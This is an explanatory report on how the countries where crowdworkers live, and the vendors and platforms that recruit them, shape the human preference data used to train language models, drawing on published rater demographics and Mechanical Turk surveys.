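# How crowdwork platform geography shapes whose preferences train language models

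## What is preference data, and who is hired to produce it?

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers from a language model a person judged better. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train on these records to bring a model's answers closer to the ones people choose. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Much of the judging is paid work, but few of the people who do it are employed by the company whose model they judge. Most are hired through crowdwork platforms, outsourcing firms and other suppliers, which recruit in some countries and not in others. A model may therefore learn the preferences of people who live where hiring was practical. It is hard to establish how far this happens, or whether anyone decides it, because AI labs publish little about their raters (also called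 annotators or labelers), the people they pay to compare, score, write or correct answers.

### From one comparison to a tuned model

A language model is first trained to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method (RLHF), shows one such model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues into executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia. Training on example answers gets the model to answer questions, and RLHF then changes largely the manner of its answers. In Lambert's example, a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another calls the stress a normal reaction, suggests a single run-through and gives the user permission to rest. Neither reply is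 wrong, so somebody has to choose between them, and people with different ideas of tact may well choose differently.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how raters compare pairs like that one for a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Three to five raters independently read the prompt and both answers. They score the pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, so they cannot declare a tie. They justify their score in a sentence or two, and may use a search engine but not another AI model. NVIDIA's team then averages the three scores that are closest together. If those three are more than two points apart, the team discards the comparison, on the reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone missed something important.

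That cleaning step affects whose judgment counts. If four raters prefer the warm reply and a fifth, raised with different manners, firmly prefers the blunt one, the filter discards the fifth rating just as it would a careless click.

The surviving comparisons train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts it until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The lab then has the language model answer many prompts, scores the answers with the reward model in place of the raters, and shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. No person needs to look at these answers. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the reward model on rankings for some 33,000 prompts and ran the last stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. They write in *Training language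 models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, "mostly our labelers and researchers". Some later methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but the raters' choices matter just as much.

The roughly 40 contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT also wrote example answers for the model to imitate. For each prompt, they ranked between four and nine answers, which yielded six to 36 pairs. They also evaluated the finished models, and preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of direct comparisons. OpenAI then hired a second group who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Both groups came from the same vendors, however, so the result does not show whether people those vendors do not reach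 would agree.

Preferences also come from sources other than paid raters. OpenAI has at times shown ChatGPT users two answers and asked them to pick one. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can often determine which answer is right. Labs also use AI feedback, in which a model judges the answers. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. Human judgment remains hardest to replace when an answer can't be verified, as with the pace of a story or the tone of advice, and culture probably matters in these cases too.

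### The suppliers

Some raters are in-house staff at AI developers, Keri Lloyd of the advisory firm Article One Advisors told Thomson Reuters. Most of what outsiders know is about raters who aren't on staff.

The oldest online arrangement is the open marketplace, where any approved client can post small tasks and registered workers choose which ones to do. The best-known example is Mechanical Turk, which Amazon launched in 2005 and advertises as having more than 500,000 independent contractors worldwide. Research panels such as Prolific are similar, but they screen people before they join and let clients request participants with particular characteristics, which makes them popular for academic studies.

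Large commercial orders more often go to vendors, companies that sell rating work to labs and find the raters themselves. Scale AI, one of the biggest, has run its own gig platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. Arends (2026) explains in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* that raters on Outlier are independent contractors paid by the task. The vendor, not the lab, decides who may open an account.

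An outsourcing office works differently. Arends describes a worker in Nairobi, under the name Grace, who worked night shifts for the outsourcing firm Sama on Meta's AI systems. She checked in by biometric scan at ten in the evening, logged off at six and earned about $230 a month before tax. In April 2026 Sama made her and more than 1,000 colleagues redundant after Meta ended the engagement. It is clear where the workers in such an office are, but less clear how many of them compare chatbot answers. "Data work" also covers labelling images, transcribing speech and removing violent posts, so a count of a country's data workers can include people whose preferences don't train language models. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) mainly maps the content moderation industry.

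Preference data also comes from networks of credentialed experts, which have grown as models have taken on harder questions. Handshake AI launched in June 2025, building on a careers platform whose 18 million users included more than 500,000 people with doctorates, according to AI for Social Impact's newsletter *Deep Dive*. The NVIDIA dataset, for example, required a relevant degree for science questions, software work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. These requirements don't restrict annotators by country, but degrees and software jobs are unevenly distributed across countries.

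These types overlap. Scale AI recruits workers by the task, but it also supplied NVIDIA with raters who had science degrees. OpenAI found its InstructGPT raters through Scale AI and on Upwork, a site where clients hire individual freelancers.

The choice of vendor may also affect the data. Scale AI managed NVIDIA's English-language and coding comparisons, and its raters tended to call one answer clearly better. The translation company Translated managed the multilingual comparisons, and its raters hedged more. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters, openly or not, to judge more strongly, but they note that the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. Anyone who compares raters in two countries faces the same problem, because an apparent difference between countries may be a difference between employers.

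### Down the contract chain

Lambert describes how a lab buys preference data. The buyer finds a vendor, signs a contract and agrees detailed instructions for the task. The judgments then arrive in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks, and a contract worth $500,000 counts as small. Timing matters because comparisons work best when the answers come from the model family under training, and old comparisons become less useful as the model changes. Vendors are short of capacity and schedule their workforces weeks ahead. These incentives suggest that buyers have good reason to take whichever qualified raters the vendor can supply on time, though Lambert does not discuss how buyers weigh location.

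There may be other companies or platforms between the vendor and the rater. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset in the NVIDIA series, reports that NVIDIA's raters held contracts through Scale AI but took their complaints to the support team of Remotasks. Microsoft has for years hosted its own rating platform, the Universal Human Relevance System, which connects to outside vendors including Appen and Clickworker, so a person can sign up with one company and do the work in another's software. Arends reports contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens.

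The best attempt to map these relationships is Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published by the Dutch non-profit SOMO in March 2026. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia between them use at least 30 intermediaries for data work. Amazon appeared to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The total covers data work of every kind, leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and rests on public sources that Silva calls likely incomplete. News articles have repeated it widely, usually without mentioning these limits. Twenty of the 30 firms have their headquarters in the United States, but that does not show where their workers are.

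The list also goes out of date quickly. When Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, Google moved to cut its ties with the company, reportedly to keep its plans from a rival. Such a switch can replace one population of raters with another, even when the decision has nothing to do with the raters.

The supply chain for preference data is secretive throughout. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta declined to disclose which annotation services they used. GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency, notes that AI has no equivalent of the public supplier disclosure that parts of the garment trade adopted. Workers know no more than outsiders about the companies further up the chain. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found projects that carried only a nickname,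 with no mention of the final client, and workers who had to sign non-disclosure agreements before they could start. One former worker could not tell AFP (2025) who her employer had been because she had signed such an agreement.

This evidence shows what the public and the workers do not know. There is less evidence about what the labs know. A lab can easily end up not knowing where its raters live, because the vendor or its subcontractor holds the accounts and payment records, and the lab receives finished judgments. OpenAI worked closely with its InstructGPT raters, answering their questions in a shared chat room, but it used a voluntary, anonymous survey to learn who they were, and 19 people replied. It also said that it could not, for legal reasons, hire contractors based on demographic criteria.

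But a buyer that wants to know where its raters are can often find out. Scale AI supplied about 200 raters, all based in the United States, for *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in NVIDIA's series. Two years later, Wang and colleagues published a breakdown by location of more than 6,400 raters, listed under 77 countries and regions. The true number of places is somewhat lower, because the list counts the United Kingdom twice (as GB and UK) and Greece twice (as GR and EL). The breakdown still shows that vendors can report location to a client. When a lab doesn't know where its raters are, the layers of contracting are part of the reason, and a failure to ask may be the rest.

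### Residence, nationality, birthplace and language

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion even from good records. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state that OpenAI's annotators are predominantly Filipino and Bangladeshi "nationals (50% of all crowd workers)". They took the claim from another paper, and it probably goes back to the InstructGPT survey, which had 19 replies from people on one early project and did not cover OpenAI's whole workforce. Readers could also mistake "Filipino nationals" for "people in the Philippines", but a Filipino rater might live in Manila, Dubai or Toronto.

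Residence is where a person lives now. Platforms and payment companies mostly go by residence, so it has the most influence on who can become a rater. It could also affect how raters judge responses, since it shapes their everyday knowledge of what a flat costs, how to see a doctor, or which sport people mean by "football". In its instructions for grading InstructGPT, OpenAI warned raters not to assume that "football" meant the American game.

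Nationality is a legal tie to a country, and people often live outside the country of their nationality. It can determine whether someone may work where they live, and it might influence how they judge a disputed border or a head of state. Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, surveyed 30 data annotators in Latin America and attributes the many responses from Colombia, Chile and Peru partly to Venezuelans who had moved there. The sample is very small, and Mushro is affiliated with a data vendor, but the migration itself is not in doubt. A platform's records would presumably list these migrants as Colombian, Chilean or Peruvian raters.

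Country of birth is a rough proxy for the manners, schooling and religion a person grew up with. Someone who left Caracas at thirty may still judge a blunt reply by the standards they learned there, but birthplace is probably a poor guide to the upbringing of someone who left at two.

Raters can only judge answers in languages they know, and the variety of the language matters too. Mushro reports that clients strongly prefer European Spanish and may pay more than three times as much for voice recordings from Spain as for recordings from Latin America. That figure is for recordings, not preference judgments, but a client with the same taste in written Spanish would end up with raters who find Mexican or Argentine phrasing slightly off. A rater's language also doesn't show where they live. Translated recruited raters for 13 languages, including French, and its raters were in France, Canada,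 Benin and dozens of other places. NVIDIA's breakdown does not match raters to languages, so it doesn't show which of them judged the French answers.

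## Where have the people who rated language models lived?

Published information about where raters live is patchy, and the best-known part is old, coming from five studies that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind released between 2020 and 2022. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) has a table comparing the countries where those studies' raters lived with those of the 1,500 people in its own academic study. According to the table, all the raters in the two Anthropic studies lived in the United States, all those in the DeepMind study lived in the United Kingdom, and OpenAI's lived in 14 countries. The original papers mostly support the table, though less definitely, and in one case the numbers don't match.

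OpenAI's two studies are the InstructGPT paper and the earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020), which covers training models to summarise posts from the forum site Reddit. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes the data behind an early chat assistant. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) paid people to provoke Anthropic's models into bad answers. DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot called Sparrow. Newer systems replaced all these models long ago, so the five studies are evidence about how the method began but can't show who rates today's models.

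NVIDIA has since published a longer series of figures. It followed *HelpSteer* with *HelpSteer2* (2024) and then *HelpSteer3* (2025), which collects written feedback and edited answers. The comparisons that Wang and colleagues published reuse the prompts and answers from *HelpSteer3*.

| Study | Supplier | Raters | Gave demographics | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues (OpenAI, 2020) | Upwork, Scale AI, Lionbridge | – | 21 | By nationality: American 45%, Filipino 30%, five others 5% each |
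| Ouyang and colleagues (OpenAI, 2022) | Upwork, Scale AI | about 40 | 19 | By nationality: Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%, seven others 5% each |
| Bai and colleagues (Anthropic, 2022) | Mechanical Turk, Upwork | about 20 produced some 80% of the data | 28 regular workers, 115 others | US for Mechanical Turk; not stated for Upwork |
| Ganguli and colleagues (Anthropic, 2022) | Mechanical Turk (307), Upwork (17) | 324 | 115 | US only |
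| Glaese and colleagues (DeepMind, 2022) | – | – | 533 | UK only |
| *HelpSteer* (NVIDIA, 2023) | Scale AI | about 200 | – | US only |
| *HelpSteer2* (NVIDIA, 2024) | Scale AI | about 1,000 | – | US only |
| *HelpSteer3* (NVIDIA, 2025) | Scale AI, Translated | over 7,000 | location only | over 80 |
| Wang and colleagues (NVIDIA, 2025) | Scale AI, Translated | over 6,400 | location only | 77 listed |

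Some people appear in more than one row. Both of Anthropic's papers describe the same 115 survey respondents, since the counts match (54 men, 60 women, 94 who identified as white). NVIDIA's two 2025 datasets may also include many of the same people, because they used the same vendors and prompts.

### OpenAI's two surveys

OpenAI asked raters for their nationality in both of its surveys. Kirk and colleagues list the answers as countries of residence, so they count a Bangladeshi who filled in the InstructGPT survey as a resident of Bangladesh. Most of the Bangladeshi raters may have lived there, but the InstructGPT survey had no question about residence.

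The figures for the summarisation study also differ. Kirk and colleagues report that 60 per cent of respondents were American and 7 per cent were Filipino, while the original paper gives 45 per cent and 30 per cent. A counting error would explain the gap. The original percentages fit a group of 20 respondents made up of nine Americans, six Filipinos and one person from each of five other countries. Counting the six Filipinos as one person reduces the total to 15, which makes the American share 60 per cent and the Filipino share 7 per cent, as in the later table. Readers who rely on that table will miss that Filipinos were almost a third of the respondents in one of the founding studies of RLHF.

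Stiennon and colleagues published the survey because, they argued, the groups a model affects should be among its raters when people disagree about what it should do. Their own raters, they wrote, were more likely to be white and American. The material was also narrow, with over 60 per cent of the Reddit posts coming from two forums about relationships. Most comparisons went to only one rater, so that person's view of what mattered in a post entered the training data without being averaged with anyone else's.

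Some of the raters were Filipino and others American, but the paper doesn't break down the ratings by nationality, so we can't tell whether this made a difference. It reports that raters agreed with OpenAI's researchers 77 per cent of the time on a subset of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent). But OpenAI had kept only raters who reached a minimum level of agreement with its researchers during training. This selection may have made the raters' judgments less varied than their nationalities would suggest.

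The nationality percentages reported for InstructGPT's raters fit 18 answers, from four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other nationalities. Ouyang and colleagues said their raters were mostly from "the US or Southeast Asia", which is true only if Bangladesh counts as Southeast Asia. Their published list of ethnic groups has no South Asian entry, and ten of the 19 respondents identified as Southeast Asian, so some Bangladeshis probably chose that as the closest option.

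Nineteen survey replies are too few to establish the nationalities of even this small workforce. Suppose OpenAI had exactly 40 contractors and 22 of them did not state a nationality. Bangladeshis could then have made up anywhere from 10 per cent of the group, if none of those 22 was Bangladeshi, to 65 per cent, if all of them were. The American share could have been anywhere from about 8 to 63 per cent. The true shares were probably nearer the middle of these ranges, but people who answer a voluntary survey may differ from those who ignore it.

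A head count is also limited because it gives equal weight to someone who rated for an afternoon and someone who rated for a year. OpenAI's surveys do not show how many judgments each nationality supplied, but Anthropic's papers give some idea of how unevenly the work can be divided.

### Labs that chose a country

Bai and colleagues invited workers on Mechanical Turk who lived in the United States and held Amazon's "master" qualification, which marks people with a strong record on the site. They then identified the most productive workers, roughly 20 people who had supplied about 80 per cent of the data. Anthropic judged these workers by how varied and sophisticated their conversations with the model were, and kept working with its favourites throughout the research. It also hired people through Upwork, though Mechanical Turk workers still supplied about four-fifths of all the data.

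Anthropic chose to restrict its main pool of workers to the United States. In a footnote, Bai and colleagues say that they had experimented with the "general and international" population of Mechanical Turk and found the quality of the data "considerably lower". Anthropic could therefore reach foreign workers, at least for a trial, so sanctions or a lack of bank accounts aren't needed to explain why the main pool was American.

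The footnote is weak evidence about foreign raters, though. The researchers relied on spot-checks and say they made no systematic study. They also seem to have relaxed two conditions at once, because "general" workers lack the master qualification wherever they live, so some of the bad data may have come from Americans without that qualification. And if the spot-checks, like the rest of the vetting, judged the quality of people's writing, they would have favoured confident writers of English, even though someone who writes awkward English can still judge well which answer is more helpful.

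Anthropic gave its raters little guidance, so it mattered a good deal who they were. It told them that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise largely left them to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It also didn't drop people for making unusual choices, and its researchers agreed with the raters only about 63 per cent of the time. The dataset therefore contains an unusually large amount of the raters' own taste, much of it from a couple of dozen Americans. Anthropic then released the data for others to use, so those preferences could reach models that it had no part in. Wang and colleagues count the dataset among the first generation of general-purpose preference datasets.

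The red-teaming study by Ganguli and colleagues was similarly lopsided. They hired 324 people, all in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get a model to say something bad. About 50 of them made 80 per cent of the attempts. At each turn the attacker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and the researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. The researchers then used those choices to train the model that scored how harmless later answers were. The safety training therefore relied from the start on the judgments of people in the United States, though neither paper tests whether people elsewhere would have chosen differently.

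A group of Americans may not be representative of the US population. Of the 115 who answered the survey, about two-thirds had a degree, compared with a third of the US population in the census figure that Ganguli and colleagues cite. Only one identified as Hispanic or Latino, compared with nearly a fifth of the population. Americans can also disagree among themselves. When three reviewers from Upwork judged whether attacks had succeeded, agreement among their ratings and the original attackers' was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Disagreement of this sort could account for some of the apparent differences between countries in other studies.

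DeepMind, which is based in London, used raters who lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language. Its survey of them had 533 respondents, by far the most of the five surveys. Google, then DeepMind's sister company under Alphabet, described several groups of raters in *LaMDA* (2022), a report on a chatbot that it had tuned with ratings of single answers. One group, which labelled answers for safety, was a "US crowdworker pool". The report acknowledges that its crowdworkers may not reflect the people who would use the system, for example because too many were aged 25 to 34.

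When these labs limited their raters to one country, they usually chose their own. Their reasons may have been practical. Researchers can check work more easily when they share its cultural references, and an American minimum wage gives an American company a simple benchmark for pay. Ganguli and colleagues used California's.

In its acknowledgements, Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) thanks its human annotators as a group and describes their work as "key to improving tuned model performance". It also thanks by name 15 people inside the company who organised annotation and checked its quality.

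### From 200 Americans to more than 80 countries

NVIDIA's datasets are the best record of a rater pool changing over time. *HelpSteer* used about 200 people in the United States. *HelpSteer2* used about 1,000, also in the United States, because NVIDIA wanted several people, up to five, to rate each answer.

Recruitment expanded abroad with *HelpSteer3*, whose raters lived in more than 80 countries. Wang and colleagues' breakdown of their comparisons shows that where the raters lived depended heavily on the kind of task, so the number of countries alone doesn't establish that they were a cross-section of the world.

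| Part of the dataset | Share of comparisons | Vendor | Where most raters were |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.0% | Scale AI | US 57.3%, UK 16.9%, Canada 10.8%, Australia 3.3%, Philippines 3.2% |
| Science and mathematics | 12.2% | Scale AI | US 58.9%, UK 17.0%, Canada 10.2%, Australia 3.1%, Mexico 3.1% |
| Code | 21.9% | Scale AI | US 25.3%, India 19.9%, Egypt 15.4%, Canada 6.8%, Palestinian territories 4.7% |
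| Multilingual | 19.9% | Translated | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1%, Taiwan 6.0%, US 5.6%, then France, Germany and Italy at 5.0% each |

For general questions in English, 89 per cent of raters lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. In the code section, only 36 per cent lived in those five countries, and more raters lived in the Palestinian territories than in the United Kingdom.

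The raters were least varied in the general section, where variety would help most in capturing the world's preferences. Programmers in Cairo and Chicago will mostly agree on whether a function runs, but they are more likely to differ over general questions, such as how to word a condolence message or advise someone who is quarrelling with a parent.

Lack of access can't explain why India supplied only 2.8 per cent of the general raters in the table, and Egypt less than 0.05 per cent. Scale AI, which managed both sections for NVIDIA, could evidently recruit and pay people in both countries, because it did so for code. Cost is also an unlikely reason. According to the ethics statement in *HelpSteer*, Scale AI takes regional living costs into account when it sets pay, so American raters were presumably among the more expensive. Somebody's selection, at some stage, made the general pool so different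 from the coding pool. NVIDIA or Scale AI may have asked for native speakers, or for people who resembled the expected users. Or Indian and Egyptian applicants may have failed an English test, or preferred coding work because it paid better. Wang and colleagues list no entry requirement specific to the general section, so the reason remains a guess.

Kenya and Nigeria, where English is an official language, have no raters in any of Scale AI's three sections, although both appear in small numbers among Translated's. Russian accounts for 6 per cent of the multilingual comparisons, yet Russia is not on the list of locations. The people who judged the Russian answers therefore lived elsewhere, unless they are listed under CB or HG, two codes that belong to no country. They may have been emigrants or Russian speakers from nearby states such as Ukraine and Moldova, which are both listed. Either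 group might see a question about the war in Ukraine, for example, differently from someone living in Russia.

A similar problem affects Chinese, the most common language in the multilingual section. Raters lived in mainland China, where simplified characters are standard, and in Taiwan and Hong Kong, which use traditional characters. NVIDIA did not separate prompts in the two scripts, so a model trained on this data learns from the preferences of all three places as a single set.

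All these percentages, like OpenAI's, are shares of raters, not of judgments. If the work was divided as unevenly as at Anthropic, a country with 3 per cent of the raters could have supplied 10 per cent of the judgments, or almost none.

### What developers disclose now

NVIDIA has a reason to document its datasets because it publishes them for other developers to train on. Companies that keep their preference data private have less reason, and Anthropic's later statements are much vaguer than its early papers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose about how they set their models' values, quotes what Anthropic wrote in 2024 about Claude 3. According to that passage, several outside platforms find and supervise the company's data workers, who pick preferred answers, grade answers against various criteria and try to provoke unsafe ones. The passage does not name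 the platforms or any country. The survey reports that Anthropic made a similar statement for Claude 4 in 2025.

In 2022 Anthropic named the platforms it had used to recruit raters for a research model, and published the raters' country, their pay and a page of demographics. In 2025, for Claude 4, a product with a vast number of users, it described the raters' tasks but didn't say who the raters were or where they lived. The 2022 raters were American, but Claude 4's may not have been. By 2025 models answered in many languages and on specialist subjects, and NVIDIA's experience suggests that developers recruit raters abroad for such work.

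*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), a paper on training chatbots from a single rating of a whole conversation, states on a standard reporting form that information on where its annotators came from was not collected. It cites a 2018 study of Mechanical Turk instead, in which 75 per cent of workers were in the United States and 16 per cent in India. Those figures were seven years old and described everyone on the site, so they may not match the people who rated the conversations. A client who admits only Americans, as Anthropic did, gets no Indian workers. Without such a limit, Indian workers might even be the majority if a task is posted during the morning in India.

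### Raters who evaluate

Developers and researchers also pay people to rate models that have already been trained. These ratings may never enter a training set, but a company can use them to choose between versions of a model or to decide what counts as a good score.

Some of this labour is in the United States and badly paid. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 interviews. One interviewee, Kirn Gill II, rates search quality for Google products. The median survey respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly for food or health care. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid when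 no tasks were available.

The survey included only Americans, so it can't show what share of the world's raters are American. It also covers data work in general, and rating search results is a different job from comparing chatbot answers. But it does show that rich countries don't send all their data work to poor ones. It also adds to what Anthropic's survey suggested about the word "American". A pool of raters in the United States may overrepresent people who need flexible work at $15 an hour, whose views on what makes good advice about money or doctors could differ from those of the better-paid people who buy the product.

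Academic papers on evaluation tend to disclose more about their raters than the labs do, though not always about the raters who matter most. *RealityTest* (2026) is a benchmark of how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, and whether models disclose it. Its participants came from Prolific, and the paper publishes a full demographic breakdown of them. Two other people labelled examples by hand to check the benchmark's automatic grader. The paper describes both as female native English speakers with training in social data science, "from a high-income country", but doesn't name the country. With only two labellers, any habits of judgment they shared would not be averaged out.

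*Activating the Annotator* (2026), a study of how to draw on people's lived experience when they label data, used 104 annotators from Prolific, of whom 59 lived in Canada and 45 in the United States. By residence, this is a narrow sample from two rich neighbouring countries, and a table like NVIDIA's would have recorded everyone as "CA" or "US". But the study also reported that the annotators were born in 23 countries, that 49 had migrated to the country where they lived, and that 38 were fluent in more than one language.

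## In which countries can people join the platforms and find work?

*Activating the Annotator* included only people in Canada and the United States, so many of the migrants in the study would probably have been left out had they stayed where they were born. A person's country can keep them out of rating work at three points. When they register, the platform decides whether to accept accounts from the country where they live. When they try to qualify for a project, the client or vendor may apply a narrower list of countries, or require a particular language or degree. People who qualify still have to find tasks at an hour when they can work, before others have done them.

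People in a country may be able to register on a platform but then find little or no work. Amazon advertised Mechanical Turk as giving access to workers in 190 countries, but that figure is based on who had registered, and a model learns only from people who find tasks. In NVIDIA's data, for example, Scale AI supplied many raters in Egypt for the coding section but almost none for the general one.

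Outsiders know Mechanical Turk's rules and workforce better than those of any other platform. Amazon closed it on 30 September 2026, but in July Amazon's *FAQs* still explained how to join. Applicants gave their country of residence, and Amazon reviewed the request within three business days. They then had to complete a tax interview and an automated identity check. Anyone who failed the check could not work on the site, and Amazon treated the result as final.

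Amazon's tax interview also excluded "U.S. persons" living outside the United States, so an American in Lisbon could not work on the site even if her Portuguese neighbour could. The site was only in English, which put off or excluded many more people without any rule about where they lived.

Workers could also lose their accounts after joining. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes a security system that could ban people for sharing an internet address, even with relatives in the same house. Such a system would probably ban more people where households are large or neighbours share a connection, though Kauffman gives no figures by country. Kauffman worked on Mechanical Turk and helped to organise Turkopticon, a workers' advocacy group.

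After registering, people saw a list of the tasks they qualified for. Clients could set the conditions, and some of the profile labels they used to select workers were available only in certain locations. Conditions that did not mention location could also favour some countries. For example, Anthropic required its main group of raters to hold Amazon's "master" qualification. Workers could not apply for it; Amazon awarded it automatically to those with high approval rates, a long record on the site and experience of varied tasks for many clients. Someone in a country that many clients excluded would have had fewer chances to build that record.

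### Who worked on Mechanical Turk

Amazon did not publish figures on where its workers lived, so researchers posted surveys on the site as paid tasks. In February 2010 Panos Ipeirotis of New York University surveyed 1,000 workers over three weeks. He found that 46.8 per cent were in the United States, 34 per cent in India and the rest in 66 other countries. In earlier surveys, 70 to 80 per cent had been American. The change came after Amazon decided to pay Indian workers in rupees. *Who Are the Crowdworkers* (2010) tracked the changing workforce through repeated surveys over almost two years.

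The abstract of Ipeirotis's *Demographics of Mechanical Turk* rounds the shares of workers to 50 per cent American and 40 per cent Indian, which overstates the Indian share by six points. But Indians' share of workers may understate how much of the work they did. They were significantly more likely than Americans to rely on Mechanical Turk as a primary source of income, and people who depend on a site probably spend longer on it.

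Most later figures come from mturk-tracker, a continuous survey described in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018). Every 15 minutes, the researchers posted a short questionnaire that one worker could complete for five cents. It took about 30 seconds, and nobody could answer more than once in 30 days. The researchers asked for city and country, and used geolocation tools to check the replies. Between March 2015 and July 2017, they collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 people.

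Three estimates of the American share circulate widely: 80 per cent in 2015, 60 per cent in 2019 and 90 per cent in early 2023. All three come from the tracker's public website, so they are not independent findings. Pew Research Center's *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study* also took its figures for early 2016 from the tracker.

| Period | United States | India | Where the figure comes from |
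|---|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | 46.8% | 34% | Ipeirotis, survey of 1,000 workers |
| May 2015 | 80% | most of the remainder | Reading from the tracker's website |
| January–February 2016 | 80% | 16% | Tracker, as reported by Pew Research Center |
| March 2015–July 2017 | 75% | 16% | Tracker, whole period, Difallah and colleagues |
| May 2019 | about 60% | about 30% | Reading from the tracker's website |
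| Early 2023 | about 90% | about 5% | Reading from the tracker's website |

The tracker's method stayed the same, so its readings are easier to compare than results from unrelated surveys, but they all share the method's faults. Difallah and colleagues found that Indian workers were considerably keener than others to take the survey, so the raw figures overstate India's share. The survey paid five cents for 30 seconds, or $6 an hour, while more than half the American workers who answered Pew's survey said they usually earned less than $5 an hour.

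The timing of the questionnaires may have added to the error. The researchers posted them at even intervals around the clock, so a quiet hour counted as much as a busy one. Pew found that activity was lowest between 5 and 11 a.m. Eastern time, and the American share of workers was smallest at 5 a.m. A survey that gives those hours the same weight as busier ones will tend to undercount Americans.

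The figures for 2019 and 2023 deserve more caution than the earlier ones because Difallah and colleagues' analysis ends in July 2017 and its corrections don't cover later years. The gap between 60 and 90 per cent is too big to dismiss, but its cause is unclear. The American share varied even more within an ordinary day, from about 45 to 90 per cent, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many hours or days it covers.

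The workforce was much more American by 2015 than it had been in 2010, and a likely explanation is that Amazon restricted sign-ups from abroad in 2012. Restricting new accounts can change the workforce quickly because workers don't stay long. Difallah and colleagues estimated that half the workers present at any time would be gone within 12 to 18 months. If the 2010 shares still held in 2012, Amazon then admitted nobody from abroad, and the number of Americans stayed the same, the foreign workforce would have shrunk to between an eighth and a quarter of its former size after three years. The American share would have risen from 47 per cent to between 78 and 88 per cent.

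The tracker's first readings, at around 80 per cent, fall within that range. The calculation is rough, and it assumes a complete ban, although Amazon may have let some people in. If new American workers had also replaced the foreigners who left, the American share would have been higher, at 87 to 93 per cent. But the calculation shows that a decision about registration could account for most of the change, without any loss of interest among Indian workers or any change in what clients wanted.

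Relaxing the rule seems to have had less effect. Around May 2016 the American share fell sharply, while the shares of Canada, Britain and other countries rose. Difallah and colleagues believe that Amazon had reversed its 2012 policy. The international share then fell slowly but steadily toward its April 2016 level. The survey did not include a question about why people left, but the new workers may have found too few tasks open to them, or been put off by payment in gift cards, the only option for many foreign workers. The episode suggests that a country can gain access to a platform without supplying many of its workers for long.

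### Registered, available and working

Clients could also reach fewer people than the number of registered workers suggested. According to Pew Research Center, a 2015 World Bank report put the total at about 500,000, not all of them active. Amazon advertised a similar figure for years. Difallah and colleagues used capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count wild animals, to estimate how many workers were available.

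The simplest form of the method compares two samples. If *n₁* people answer the survey in one month, *n₂* answer in another and *m* answer in both, the estimated population is *n₁* × *n₂* ÷ *m*. With 1,000 people in each month and 50 in both, the estimate is 20,000. A small overlap implies a large population, because most people in the second sample were not in the first.

This formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer. On Mechanical Turk, some people were online all day while others logged in twice a year. Frequent users were more likely to appear in both samples, which increased the overlap and made the population look smaller than it was. An earlier study that relied on this assumption estimated that about 7,300 workers were available for academic experiments. Difallah and colleagues allowed for differences in activity and estimated a total of at least 100,000 workers,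 with about 2,000 working at any moment.

The advertised workforce was therefore up to five times as large as the available workforce, and about 250 times as large as the number of people working when a client posted a task. Most countries must have had very few available workers. The Philippines, which ranked fifth, supplied 0.35 per cent of the workers in the tracker survey, or about 140 people over 28 months.

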